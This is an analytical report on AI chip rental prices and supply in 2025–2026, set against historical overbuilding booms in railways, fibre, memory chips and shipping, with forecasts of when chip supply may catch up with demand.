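Factory output shows how much compute is being added. To see how badly people want what already exists, we can look at rental prices. The longest public record of these covers the H100, which dates from 2023. The figures below come from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The contract column gives the middle half of the prices in SemiAnalysis' survey of one-year deals. The other column is a broader index that combines the survey with prices from many cloud providers.

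| Period | One-year H100 contract, per hour | Composite index, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $4.77 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $3.60 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | not given |

For two years the H100 lost value, much as ageing computers usually do. Its contract rental price then rose 38 per cent, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, taking the middle of each range. The chip was by then three years old, and two newer generations of competitors were in use or on the way. CNAS says the H100 cost more to rent in 2026 than several years earlier. On these figures, it cost slightly more than in mid-2024 but less than a one-year contract did in 2023.

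SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, published in the spring, reports that half the providers the firm asked for a modest 64 H100s or H200s had none. It also reports that customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some renters paid $14 an hour for B200s (the first chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation) on Amazon's spot market, where the provider can take a chip back at short notice. A few had begun to sublet parts of their clusters.

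Demand from AI agents was one cause. The memory shortage was another, because server makers raised prices by more than their costs rose, and some rental companies delayed or dropped projects that were no longer profitable. The large AI developers also renewed their leases on older chips, so those chips did not return to the market. SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps developers find chips to rent, which gives it access to private deals but also some financial interest in an active market.

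Rental prices kept rising, with interruptions. Ornn's H100 price, which tracks completed rental deals, reached a record $2.94 an hour in late May and then fell by 3 to 9 per cent, according to Leodex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows*. By September, Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) were reporting in *ClusterMAX 3.0*, a review of cloud providers, that GPU supply had "gone to zero". Ornn's B200 price rose from $6.38 an hour in early September to $8.92 in early December, despite a fall in November.

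As late as autumn 2025, rental companies had idle AI chips and undercut one another to attract customers, and many analysts expected H100 rental prices to keep falling. Four or five months later, there were almost no chips left to rent. Since the market tightened so quickly, it might also loosen quickly.

### The turn in November 2026

SemiAnalysis reported that contract prices for the strongest Blackwell chips, the B300 and the GB300 (which comes in racks of 72 closely linked chips), fell by 10 per cent in November. This was the first monthly fall on record for most contract lengths, according to *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻.

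SpaceX, which owns the data centres that Elon Musk's xAI built, had already cut its prices. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reports that its rent for small Blackwell clusters fell from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. Big customers such as Anthropic and Google already paid roughly that rate, so the cut only removed a surcharge on small renters.

Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which are H100s with more and faster memory. SpaceX is offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 per cent below the market rate of $6.53. In May, Runtime's *Anthropic's desperate search for compute* reported that Anthropic had taken all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 site in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 GPUs. The 50,000 H200s equal less than a quarter of that number. They are also old, and Anthropic may be giving them up because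 it has found better chips. Still, the decision is a change from the spring, when developers were renewing every H100 and H200 lease they could.

The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also describes a sudden excess of supply. Its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cites brokers who say that some AI start-ups are quietly trying to pass on servers they had committed to rent. One would expect this if buyers had ordered extra compute during the shortage for fear of going without.

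SemiAnalysis attributes the fall in prices to new supply, and 华尔街见闻 lists three sources of it. Nvidia and several partners are bringing more than 600 megawatts of capacity online, mostly for contracts of one to three years. SpaceX is building as much as 3 gigawatts and plans to find customers afterwards. The new American rule on remote access has also freed about 300 megawatts that had been rented to foreign customers.

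The amount of compute released by the rule is uncertain. The head of one rental company guessed that about 1 gigawatt would come back, over three times SemiAnalysis's figure, and thought even that would be too little to cause a glut (Сизов, 2026, *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report). In the same report, Ornn's head of markets calls the November dip a one-time drop after the rule, and the head of research at Silicon Data, another price tracker, has seen no effect on demand.

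There is some reason to worry about demand, though. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, notes that the price of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI developers bill customers for, plunged in 2026 while GPU rents rose. Customers used far more AI, but growth in their spending on it slowed sharply. An economist at Ramp, which tracks business spending, found that spending growth was slowing most among the heaviest users. Spending was still growing, so this does not contradict the rebound argument that cheaper AI raises total spending on compute. But GPU rents cannot keep rising faster than customers' spending indefinitely.

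Musk disputes that the market is weakening. In a post on 28 November, he said that rents were falling for deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer but had risen significantly for some tightly connected clusters. He also said that SpaceX's average rent per GPU was rising, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). SpaceX rents out GPUs, so Musk has a stake in this claim, and he published no figures. He has also said that SpaceX wants to rent GB300s from others to run its Grok models, so that its Colossus 2 site can focus on training, and that it will take only chips that are already switched on. That request fits a shortage of working capacity better than it fits a surplus.

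### What a rental price can and cannot show

Published prices don't always reflect a shortage. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the price of one-year H100 contracts rose by 38 per cent, but SemiAnalysis's composite index slipped from $2.84 to $2.80. Many cloud providers seldom change their hourly price for on-demand chips, so when demand rises, the chips sell out, as H100s did in February. In that case, the share of chips in use is a better sign of scarcity than the price.

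Indexes also differ on how high prices are. Within about a week of 1 December, SemiAnalysis put the B200 at $6.62 an hour, Ornn put it at $8.92, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put it at $9.52. The highest figure is 44 per cent above the lowest. That same week, rental prices rose for the B200, H100 and H200 but fell for the B300. A 10 per cent monthly change in one chip's price is small compared with these differences, so it should count only when other evidence supports it.

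One reason for the spread is that little compute is rented on short terms. For most of 2026, developers and the big clouds committed nearly all new chips to contracts of about five years, and deals under three years were so rare that a handful could move the price. SemiAnalysis interprets November's fall partly as a return to normal trading, because buyers could now reserve up to 20,000 GB300s from February 2027 and had real offers to bargain over. S&P Global began publishing daily GPU prices on 1 December to provide a common standard. But as 吳 (2026) reports in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*, these prices cover only on-demand and interruptible chips, and most compute is rented on contract.

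The length of a contract affects the price more than almost anything else. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, collected disclosures and estimates of what a megawatt of AI capacity earns in a year:

| Length of commitment | Revenue per megawatt per year |
|---|---|
| Three to six months (CoreWeave) | about $40 million |
| Ninety days' notice after an initial period (SpaceX, estimated by HSBC) | $22–50 million |
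| Three years (IREN) | over $20 million |
| Five years (several deals) | $9.7–18.7 million |

A renter who signs for five years at $18.7 million a year pays $93.5 million. Suppose the first six months are worth $20 million, the short-term price for that period. The remaining four and a half years then cost $73.5 million, or about $16 million a year. On that reading, both sides expect compute to be worth less than half of today's short-term price for most of the contract. This inference is rough. Owners accept less on long contracts because banks will lend against them, and the cheapest deal in the table, between IREN and Microsoft, predates the 2026 surge. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that much of the scarcity premium in 2026 was for getting chips immediately.

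Rents are also hard to compare across chip generations, because a rent buys an hour on a chip and not a fixed amount of work. Nishball and colleagues found that the best GB300 set-up produced about 17 times as many tokens per chip as the best H100 set-up when both used the same number format. At that ratio, a GB300 at $10 an hour does as much work per dollar as an H100 at 59 cents an hour, so rents per chip can rise while the cost of the work falls. The ratio also makes the recovery in H100 rents strong evidence of a shortage, because few people would pay over $2 an hour for an H100 if they could easily rent the newer chip.

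### A glut, an easing or a split market?

The test for a glut is whether rents still cover the full cost of compute. Nvidia's founder Jensen Huang has estimated that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion, or $50 million a megawatt. SemiAnalysis counts about 480 GB300s per megawatt, so each one costs roughly $104,000, including its share of the building and power equipment.

Recovering $104,000 over five years with a 10 per cent return takes about $27,500 a year. If we allow a generous $6,000 a year for electricity and upkeep, and assume the owner rents the chip out 80 per cent of the time, the full cost is about $4.80 per rented hour. This estimate tends to be too high, because buildings last much longer than five years. If the chip and everything around it were worthless after three years, the cost would be about $6.80.

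SpaceX's reduced rent for small Blackwell clusters is $10–12, so short-term renters were still paying about twice the full cost after the cuts. If every owner dropped the price to $5, buyers would want far more chips than exist. November's fall in prices removed only part of the premium created by this shortage. Five-year contracts carry little or no premium.

The overhang that The Information describes is limited to particular batches of servers whose owners had hoped for autumn prices. There is no sign yet of idle capacity across the market. There is little sign of slack at the chip factories either. In October, TSMC's chairman still called the gap between supply and demand large.

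The shortage has eased, but unevenly. Musk attributes the difference to a cluster's size and networking. SemiAnalysis lent this some support in August when it estimated that large blocks of compute available soon could earn up to $50 billion per gigawatt a year, or about $12.50 per GPU-hour. But the 20,000 GB300s on offer for February are four times Musk's 5,000-chip limit, and they come in tightly linked racks. The delivery date seems to matter at least as much as the size. Compute that is running today is scarce and expensive, but buyers have begun to have a choice if they can wait a few months.

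The fall could be a pause like the one in May or the start of a longer decline. Further cuts in short-term rents alone would not show which, because rents could halve before they reached full cost. Stronger evidence of a coming glut would be new five-year contracts priced below the cost of building, unused on-demand chips at several large clouds, or customers giving up their places in TSMC's queue.

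All three sources of November's extra supply owned Nvidia chips with processors made by TSMC, so the easing did not reduce supplier concentration.

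## How did earlier building booms end?

Investors have overbuilt before, often with equipment that was expensive, slow to add and hard to use for anything else. Five cases resemble AI chips closely enough to compare: British railways in the 1840s, American fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s, memory chips since the 1980s, merchant ships in the 2000s, and the chip shortage that began in 2020. In each, earnings rose well above full cost, companies ordered new capacity, and much of it arrived when buyers would no longer pay enough to cover that cost. The cases differ in how quickly the glut came and how many companies survived it.

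| Boom | What set it off | Lead time | From peak price to glut | Price fall | What became of the assets | Suppliers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1843–50 | Rising dividends, cheap credit, good harvests | About a year to start, then several to build | 2–4 years | Railway shares: 64% | Stayed in service | Many mergers, but over 100 companies until 1923 |
| US long-haul fibre, 1996–2002 | Deregulation, inflated traffic forecasts | About 3 years for a national network | About 1 year | Shares in Corning, a fibre maker: about 99% | Mostly unused at first, filled over many years | Five builders' networks under one owner by 2017 |
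| Memory chips (1995–98 cycle) | Windows 95 and the PC boom | 2–4 years for a new fab today | Under 1 year | Standard chips: about 75% in 1996 | Fabs kept running, often under a rival | Over 20 in the 1990s, 3 main ones today |
| Dry-bulk ships, 2003–16 | Growth in world trade, especially with China | 1–4 years | Months | Freight index: 94% in 7 months | Sailed at low rates, sat idle or went for scrap | Still very many; the largest owns about 3% of the fleet |
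| Chip shortage, 2020–23 | Pandemic demand, then duplicate orders | 2–4 years for a new fab | About 1 year | Standard memory chips: 68% in 2 years | Fabs cut output, then filled with AI orders | No change |

The price falls are only roughly comparable, because share prices drop as soon as investors expect lower profits, while freight rates and chip prices drop when customers have more to choose from.

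### Gluts that came while demand was growing

*Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) dates the start of the Railway Mania to 1843. A good harvest that year helped to end a depression, interest rates were low, and lines from an earlier boom had begun to pay attractive dividends. Railway companies needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, so the number of miles it approved each year is a good measure of enthusiasm. Parliament approved 91 miles in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Britain had only about 2,000 miles of railway when the mania began. If every line approved by the end of 1848 had been built, it would have had almost 12,000. About 60 per cent of that network existed by 1852.

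Railway shares peaked in July 1845, but spending on construction kept rising until 1847, when it reached about £44 million, nearly as much as the national government's budget. Shareholders were still paying for construction in 1850, after four years of falling share prices. By then they had spent so much on unfinished lines that completing them for a small return was better than abandoning them for none. The owner of a half-built data centre would face a similar choice.

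Promoters had told investors that new railway lines would cost about £20,000 a mile and take in £2,000 a mile each year, or 10 per cent of the cost before running expenses such as coal and wages. According to *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012), the lines cost 50 to 100 per cent more than forecast and mostly took in £1,000 to £1,500 a mile each year. At the middle of both ranges, annual revenue was 3.6 per cent of the cost, before the same expenses.

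Rail travel was still growing. Odlyzko's figures for the whole network show total revenue rising by about 56 per cent between 1845 and 1850. But mileage rose by 161 per cent, so revenue per mile fell from £3,470 to £2,080.

American telecom companies made the same mistake with a more extreme forecast. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 let them enter one another's markets, and several began to lay fibre-optic cable across the country. WorldCom, which ran a large part of the internet's main network, told audiences that traffic doubled every 100 days. At that rate, traffic would grow about 25,000-fold in four years. Odlyzko, then at AT&T, and his colleague Kerry Coffman estimated in 1998 that traffic was doubling about once a year, which gives a 16-fold increase over four years.

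Odlyzko puts the cost of the new long-haul networks at around $100 billion. Estimates from 2001 suggested that less than a tenth of the fibre carried any traffic. That figure overstates the glut somewhat, because extra strands cost little once a company has dug the trench. But Global Crossing, Williams Communications and WorldCom all filed for bankruptcy in 2002, and shares in Corning, which made the fibre, fell from over $100 in 2000 to little more than $1.

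Memory makers overbuilt in 1995, when they expected Windows 95 to lead people to buy computers with more memory. Sales of personal computers did rise by more than 15 per cent in 1996, but the price of a standard 16-megabit memory chip fell by about three quarters that year because several makers had expanded at once. Similar slumps followed in 2001, 2007–09, 2011–12, 2019 and 2022–23.

All three industries ended up with a glut while demand was still rising, because they had built for even faster growth. Even if people want much more AI in 2029 than in 2026, there could still be a glut of compute if demand grows less than builders now assume.

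### How double ordering inflates demand

The duplicate orders of the 2020–2023 shortage show how builders can overestimate demand. In 1997, Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang described such ordering as a "shortage game", in which every customer acts sensibly but their orders become useless as a forecast.

Suppose customers need 120 units in total and factories can make 100. The factories share these out in proportion to orders, so each customer gets five sixths of what it asks for. Customers respond by ordering a fifth more than they need, which raises total orders to 144. Now the factories can fill only 69 per cent of each order, so customers raise their orders again, to 173 and then 207. Orders are now twice what the factories can make, though the real shortfall is still 20 units. If a new fab raises output to 120, customers get what they need and cancel the other 87 units they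 ordered.

In spring 2022, buyers were waiting an average of more than 26 weeks for a chip, about twice as long as before the pandemic. A surplus appeared within months. In August, Nvidia announced charges of about $1.3 billion, mostly for inventory it no longer expected to sell. Micron's annual revenue halved between 2022 and 2023. The contract price of a standard 8-gigabit memory chip fell from $4.10 in autumn 2021 to $1.30 in September 2023, according to the research firm TrendForce. Despite the surplus, carmakers were still short of some older kinds of chip in early 2023.

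It is hard to tell how much double ordering there is in 2026. In the example above, a few more rounds of rising orders would turn a small shortfall into the threefold gap that TSMC's chairman described in late 2025. But double ordering is easiest when a buyer can place the same order with several suppliers. Memory has three main makers, while leading-edge AI processors usually come only from TSMC. A customer can still ask TSMC for more than it needs, though TSMC can compare the request with that customer's record.

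Contracts are also stricter this time. In a September 2026 article about a debate between two chip analysts, Ben Bajarin and Jay Goldberg, 华尔街见闻 reported that suppliers held off on major expansion until Nvidia, Broadcom and the big cloud companies signed large long-term purchase agreements in late 2025 and early 2026. Goldberg still expects customers to cancel duplicate orders once deliveries speed up. If the contracts hold, customers will have to pay for chips they don't need. That would protect the chip makers' revenue for a while, but it wouldn't prevent a surplus of chips.

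### Do investors mistake temporary earnings for lasting ones?

Perhaps builders are unlucky, forecasting as well as anyone could before an event like the 2008 financial crisis hits them. Or they might regularly mistake a few good years for the new normal, in which case high profits would predict low returns. Greenwood and Hanson (2015), in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, tested which explanation is closer to the truth using dry-bulk ships, which carry cargoes such as iron ore, coal and grain.

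Dry-bulk shipping suits the question because it has many small owners, similar ships within each class, and an active second-hand market. The price of a used ship therefore reflects what buyers expect it to earn. If buyers forecast well, a ship bought in a boom should on average return about as much as one bought in a slump, because its higher earnings offset its higher price. If buyers expect the boom to last longer than it does, they will pay too much and earn a lower return.

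Greenwood and Hanson took prices, hire rates and industry investment from 1976 to 2010 from Clarksons, a shipping data firm. Their return on a ship consists of what it earns plus the change in its resale price, minus what a safe investment would have paid over the same period. Doshchyn (2023), in *Sinking Ships*, who largely follows their method, sets out the annual earnings of a mid-sized "Panamax" carrier as

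net earnings = 357 × daily hire rate − 365 × daily crew cost − depreciation.

A ship worth $40 million that hires out for $20,000 a day earns about $3.4 million a year, after allowing for eight days of maintenance, crew costs of about $6,000 a day in 2011 dollars, and annual depreciation of 4 per cent of the ship's value. At $50,000 a day, two and a half times the hire rate, it earns about $14.1 million, more than four times as much. Small changes in the demand for shipping can therefore produce very large changes in profit.

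Greenwood and Hanson found that high current earnings, high used-ship prices and high investment in new ships each tended to be followed by low returns. Owners who bought or ordered ships at those times had, on average, overpaid.

Greenwood and Hanson explained this with a model in which shipowners make two errors. Owners expect a rise in demand to last longer than it will, and they underestimate how many ships their competitors will order in response. Greenwood and Hanson needed both errors to fit the model to the data, and they found that even modest errors could cause dramatic swings in prices and investment.

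For example, suppose a ship earns $10 million more than normal this year, and 60 per cent of the extra profit carries over from each year to the next. The extra profits will total $25 million, ignoring interest. A buyer who thinks 70 per cent carries over will expect $33 million and be willing to pay a third more for them. If rivals are also ordering ships, less than 60 per cent will carry over, and the buyer will have overpaid by even more.

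Doshchyn disputes Greenwood and Hanson's main result. He extended the data to 2020 and estimated the relationship between ship prices and later returns separately for global recessions and for all other times. During recessions it was strong. When ship prices were one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) lower, returns were 12 percentage points higher over the next 12 months and 25 points higher over 24 months. Outside recessions he found no reliable relationship, writing that "good times do not predictably lead to bad times". He attributes the different result to his longer dataset, small changes in how he built it, and a more demanding statistical test.

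His explanation is about cash rather than forecasting. When earnings collapse in a recession, indebted owners have to sell, and the companies that would normally buy their ships are also short of money. Anyone who still has cash can then buy ships for less than they are really worth. As evidence, he shows that court-ordered auctions of ships increase sharply in recessions.

Ship prices collapsed after 2008. A five-year-old Panamax cost around $90 million in mid-2008. By early 2016 the price was $13 million, according to Marine Link, slightly less than the $14 million it had cost at the end of 1999. Container lines ordered many ships when trade was booming in the mid-2000s and took delivery of many of them after the crisis, when there was too little cargo to fill them (Jeon 2017). But a buyer who paid $14 million for the Panamax in 1999 and hired it out for ten years would have earned about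 $66.5 million after operating costs. This fits both explanations, since 1999 was a bad year for shipping and the following decade included its greatest boom.

Railway historians disagree in a similar way. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, found that railway investors forecast dividends well in the short term but poorly further ahead. He calls them short-sighted but rational, because they priced railway shares much like other companies' shares, given the growth they expected. The history website *Railway Mania* also blames investors who hoped that recent profit gains would last, and adds that paying for shares in instalments let them commit to more than they could afford. Odlyzko is less forgiving. He argues that by mid-1846 anyone could have worked out from published figures that the railways as a whole were going to disappoint, and that the calculation appeared in a widely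 read survey that October.

Doshchyn's result is a reason not to treat high rents for AI chips in 2026 as a sign of a coming glut. If he is right, investors could not have predicted from prices when shipping booms would end. But his account of recessions also applies to AI companies that have borrowed to buy chips. If rents fell sharply, these companies would have to sell their chips when few others could afford them, and buyers with cash would get them cheaply.

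### Why a bust can leave fewer suppliers

When memory chip makers failed or left the business, competitors often bought their assets. Intel began as a memory company and left the main memory business in 1985, during a collapse in prices. Texas Instruments sold its memory plants to Micron in 1998. Hyundai and LG of South Korea merged their chip businesses in 1999 to form what is now SK Hynix, and NEC and Hitachi of Japan combined their memory businesses in what became Elpida. Qimonda of Germany became insolvent in 2009. Elpida went bankrupt in 2012, and Micron bought it the following year. Many of the factories kept running, so the number of producers fell much faster than production capacity.

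Busts are especially hard on equipment makers, because their sales depend on how fast the installed base grows rather than on its size. Suppose that AI chips last five years and that customers have doubled their purchases every year, from 1 unit to 2, 4, 8 and 16. They now have 31 units. If they want 20 per cent more compute next year, they need about 6 more units, plus 1 to replace the oldest. Chip sales fall from 16 units to about 7, a drop of 55 per cent, even though customers are using more compute than ever. A chip maker that borrowed to build fabs for 32 units, expecting sales to double again, might not survive.

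A company that leaves the memory industry has difficulty returning. Each generation of memory requires new machines and a new manufacturing process, so a company that misses a generation during a slump starts the next boom behind its rivals. The need for new equipment and processes also limits what a newcomer can gain by buying a failed maker's fab at a discount, because the fab soon needs another large investment.

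Dry-bulk shipping, in contrast, has been through some of the worst busts of any industry and still has many owners, the largest of which has only about 3 per cent of the fleet. A ship works equally well for any owner, shipyards will build for anyone who can pay, and an owner who sold out in 2009 could return in 2010. Companies that rent out AI chips resemble shipowners in this respect, while companies that make the chips resemble the memory industry. A bust would therefore be more likely to permanently reduce the number of chip makers than the number of rental companies. It could still concentrate the rental business, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google could afford to buy the data centres of smaller rivals that ran out of cash.

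Railways and fibre fall somewhere in between. Campbell and Turner, in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*, argue that established railways built new routes and merged with other companies to defend their territory, and that this was reasonable even though it hurt their profits. For example, three small lines in the east of England merged into the East Anglian Railway in 1847, which became part of the Great Eastern in 1862. Britain still had more than 100 railway companies until Parliament grouped most of them into four in 1923. Fibre consolidated faster. Level 3, which survived the crash, bought the networks of Williams, Broadwing and Global Crossing over the following decade. CenturyLink had meanwhile bought Qwest, another of the big builders, and in 2017 it bought Level 3.

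The rising cost of each new generation of fabs must also have contributed to this consolidation in memory. It probably explains most of the decline in the number of companies making leading-edge logic chips, where price cycles have been milder. Around two dozen companies could make those chips in the early 2000s, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel remain. Most likely, rising costs reduce the number of companies the industry can support, and busts determine when the weaker ones leave. Governments sometimes prevent or delay these exits. South Korean banks, some under state control, rescued SK Hynix's predecessor in the early 2000s, and Japan supported Elpida in 2009, though it survived for only three more years.

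Both the number of surviving producers and their location matter for oversight. In the mid-1990s, a government that wanted to restrict sales of advanced memory would have needed the cooperation of at least Japan, South Korea, Germany and the United States. Today's three main producers are headquartered in South Korea and the United States. Memory has become easier for a few governments to control since the 1990s, even though it has been cheap and plentiful several times in that period.

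A glut in AI chips could have the same effect. TSMC's profit margins are wide enough to carry it through a long slump. A competitor still paying for its first advanced fab would be in much more danger, because it would be losing money at a time when customers could get all the chips they needed from TSMC. Its survival might depend on a government covering its losses.

### How far does the comparison hold?

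The assets in these cases had very different lifespans. A bulk carrier sails for about 25 years, fibre can carry traffic for decades, and Victorian railways lasted long enough for later generations to benefit. People sometimes defend bubbles because they leave useful assets behind, as Britain's left it with railways. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, put this view to Odlyzko and to the financial historians William Quinn and John Turner, who were less enthusiastic. The argument is weaker still for AI chips, which may be worth little after five years, though the buildings, power connections and fabs would last longer.

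Chips' short lives should also make a glut of chips shorter than a glut of ships, but the effect is limited because most of the equipment is new when a boom ends. In the earlier example, where purchases doubled every year, the oldest chips make up only about 3 per cent of the 31 units. If customers stopped buying, a fifth of the installed base would take about three years to wear out. Owners would switch off some chips sooner, because newer ones do far more work for the same electricity. Fabs would not disappear so quickly, and a surplus of them could depress the price of new chips after the surplus of old chips had gone.

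Another difference is that AI infrastructure may be harder to overbuild. Bajarin argues that railways, canals and mobile networks all ended in serious overcapacity, but that physical limits on how fast fabs and data centres can be built reduce this risk for AI. *Time to Build and Fluctuations in Bulk Shipping* (Kalouptsidi, 2014) offers some support. It used a model of shipowners' decisions to estimate what would happen without construction delays, and found that ship prices would be lower and investment would be higher and more volatile. Delays therefore do hold back building to some extent.

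Physical limits didn't prevent overbuilding in earlier booms. Railways faced them too. In autumn 1845, promoters were so desperate for engineers that they woke students in the middle of the night to offer them work. Memory makers need the same kinds of cleanrooms and machines as makers of AI chips, but they have had repeated gluts. Delays slow construction, but they also force companies to commit money before they know what their competitors are doing. Goldberg points out that Micron is building seven large memory fabs while TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are also expanding. Each project faces physical limits, but their combined output could still exceed demand.

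The scale of AI spending also doesn't show whether this boom will end in a glut. CNAS reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned to invest almost $700 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure. That is a little over 2 per cent of American output. Odlyzko estimates that British railway investment in 1847 was equivalent to more than $1 trillion in the American economy of about 2010, or roughly 7 per cent of output. AI investment would therefore have to roughly triple to match the Railway Mania as a share of output. But the fibre boom was far smaller than the railway boom and still ended in a glut.

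A more basic problem with learning from famous busts is that people choose them because they were busts. According to Wang and Chen's summary of the research, industries whose share prices rise sharply are more likely to crash afterwards, but their average returns are not necessarily lower. The main study they rely on, published by Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You in 2019, looked at every American industry since the 1920s whose shares had at least doubled over two years, after adjusting for the wider market. Of 40 such cases, 21 lost 40 per cent or more of their value within the next two years. The study covers share prices rather than capacity, but a crash rate of about one in two is still a better starting point than a list of famous busts.

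After Britain's first big railway boom, in the 1830s, demand grew enough to use the new lines. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, estimates that investors spent the equivalent of about $2 trillion in today's American economy. The network grew almost tenfold between 1833 and 1843, from 208 miles to 2,044. The lines cost about 50% more than planned, share prices fell in 1837, and at the end of 1841 a railway newspaper admitted that almost any other investment would have paid better. Traffic and dividends then rose, and Odlyzko found that the original investors eventually earned more than the market as a whole. He notes that writing about manias concentrates on spectacular collapses and rarely mentions this boom.

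AI chips have already gone through something similar on a smaller scale. Some H100s sat idle in autumn 2025, but conclusions about the boom based on those idle chips would have been wrong by the following spring.

The first railway boom was a poor guide to the next one, though. Investors in the 1840s remembered that the sceptics of the 1830s had been wrong, so they ignored sceptics who turned out to be right. The losses of the 1840s did not put people off for good, either. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) describes a third boom, which added about as many miles of railway as the second.

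Even in the successful boom, investors who bought railway shares at the peak in 1836 waited about seven years before it was clear that they had done well. Their track was still nearly as good as new by then. An AI chip bought in 2026 with a five-year life would be worn out by 2031, two years before demand caught up on the same timetable.

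## When is supply likely to catch up with demand?

Most of the fabs that could end the shortage will produce little before 2028. If demand keeps growing as fast as buyers now forecast, compute will stay scarce through 2027. The shortage could end sooner if AI developers earn less than they planned, if lenders stop funding data centres, or if companies or governments slow AI development.

### New supply, by date

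In January 2026, TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, told investors that the company's record spending in 2026 would add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027, because a new fab takes two to three years to build. He expected capacity to rise significantly in 2028 and 2029, and hoped the gap between supply and demand would narrow then. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, which quotes him, argues that TSMC's caution was slowing the whole AI industry, and that only a serious competitor would persuade it to take more risk.

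TSMC has since taken somewhat more risk without one. In January it planned to spend $52–56 billion in 2026. It now plans to spend $60–64 billion, about 50 per cent more than the $41 billion it spent in 2025. 张 cites forecasts for 2027 ranging from $75 billion, the average in a Bloomberg survey, to $90 billion, from the bank UBS. Fabs that TSMC starts with that money would open in 2029 or 2030.

The long-term orders that persuaded other suppliers to expand came only in late 2025 and early 2026. 华尔街见闻 estimates that building and certifying a plant for memory, packaging or substrates (the boards that connect a chip to its server) takes 24 to 36 months, so little of the new capacity can produce in volume before 2028. A shortage of any one part, even a cheap one, can limit the output of finished chips.

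| Date | New supply |
|---|---|
| 2027 | TSMC doubles its yearly output of 2-nanometre chips |
| Third quarter of 2027 | TSMC's second Arizona fab starts mass production, earlier than planned |
| First half of 2028 | TSMC's additional 3-nanometre fab in Tainan starts mass production |
| 2028 | TSMC's 1.4-nanometre process enters mass production, and the new memory and packaging plants begin to deliver |
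| 2028–29 | Most of TSMC's 2026 investment starts to produce |
| 2029–30 | Fabs that TSMC starts in 2027 open |

The 2-nanometre plan comes from 郑, and the dates for particular fabs from 张.

Supply will still grow quickly before 2028. JPMorgan estimates that chip makers shipped 10.1 million AI chips in 2025 and will ship 16.3 million in 2026 (up 61 per cent) and 23.3 million in 2027 (up 43 per cent). *Weekly*, an edition of a chip-industry newsletter, quotes a projection that the installed base will double about every nine months and reach 200 million chips by the end of 2028, ten times its 2026 level. JPMorgan's estimates add up to only about 50 million chips over three years, so the projection presumably counts each new chip as several older ones.

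AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in GPUs, has promised to massively increase its supply in 2027, according to TechSpot's *AMD vows to massively increase AI chip supply in 2027* (2026). But TSMC makes AMD's advanced chips too, so much of that increase will use wafers that Nvidia or Google would otherwise have bought.

### Who expects what

| Forecaster | Forecast | Main reason | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
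| TSMC | Supply tighter in 2027 than in 2026 | Customers keep raising their orders | Sells the scarce chips, but would own any idle fabs |
| Nvidia | Supply will limit its sales in 2027 | Memory, above all | Wants investors to expect growth |
| Michael Dell, head of the server maker Dell | Shortage "probably worse" in 2027 | AI has advanced faster than anyone can build a fab | His company gains on rivals when supply is tight |
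| SK Hynix | Memory possibly short until 2030 | AI needs more memory than fabs can add | Sells memory |
| Ben Bajarin, analyst | Tightest in 2027, slightly short in 2028 | Video, audio and longer reasoning use more compute | Has no chips to sell |
| Jay Goldberg, analyst | Glut in 2028 | Every chip boom so far has ended in overcapacity | Has no chips to sell |

Nobody in the table expects the shortage to ease in 2027. The sellers benefit if customers believe this forecast, because worried customers order early and accept higher prices. But construction times, which anyone can check, support the forecast.

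TSMC has the least reason to exaggerate. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026) reports that the company's October estimate of demand already allowed for customers' finances and the power their data centres would need. TSMC had sent a team to the United States to look at power supply and construction. But its forecasts of its own sales change quickly. In June, when Wei warned that supply would fall short for years, TSMC expected sales to grow by more than 30 per cent in 2026, according to The Business Times' *TSMC CEO warns chip supply won’t meet AI-fuelled demand for years* (2026). By October it expected about 44 per cent. Higher prices may explain part of the difference, but TSMC raised its forecast this much within a few months, so it may also underestimate how much it can sell in 2027.

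In August, Nvidia told investors that its customers' plans implied a doubling of revenue the following year, but that its suppliers could support growth of only about 70 per cent. Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, puts the unmet demand at more than $100 billion. Those growth rates imply that customers want about 18 per cent more than Nvidia can deliver, so the gap would close if they bought 15 per cent less than planned. The gap is far smaller than the threefold one Wei described in late 2025, and some of it may be duplicate orders.

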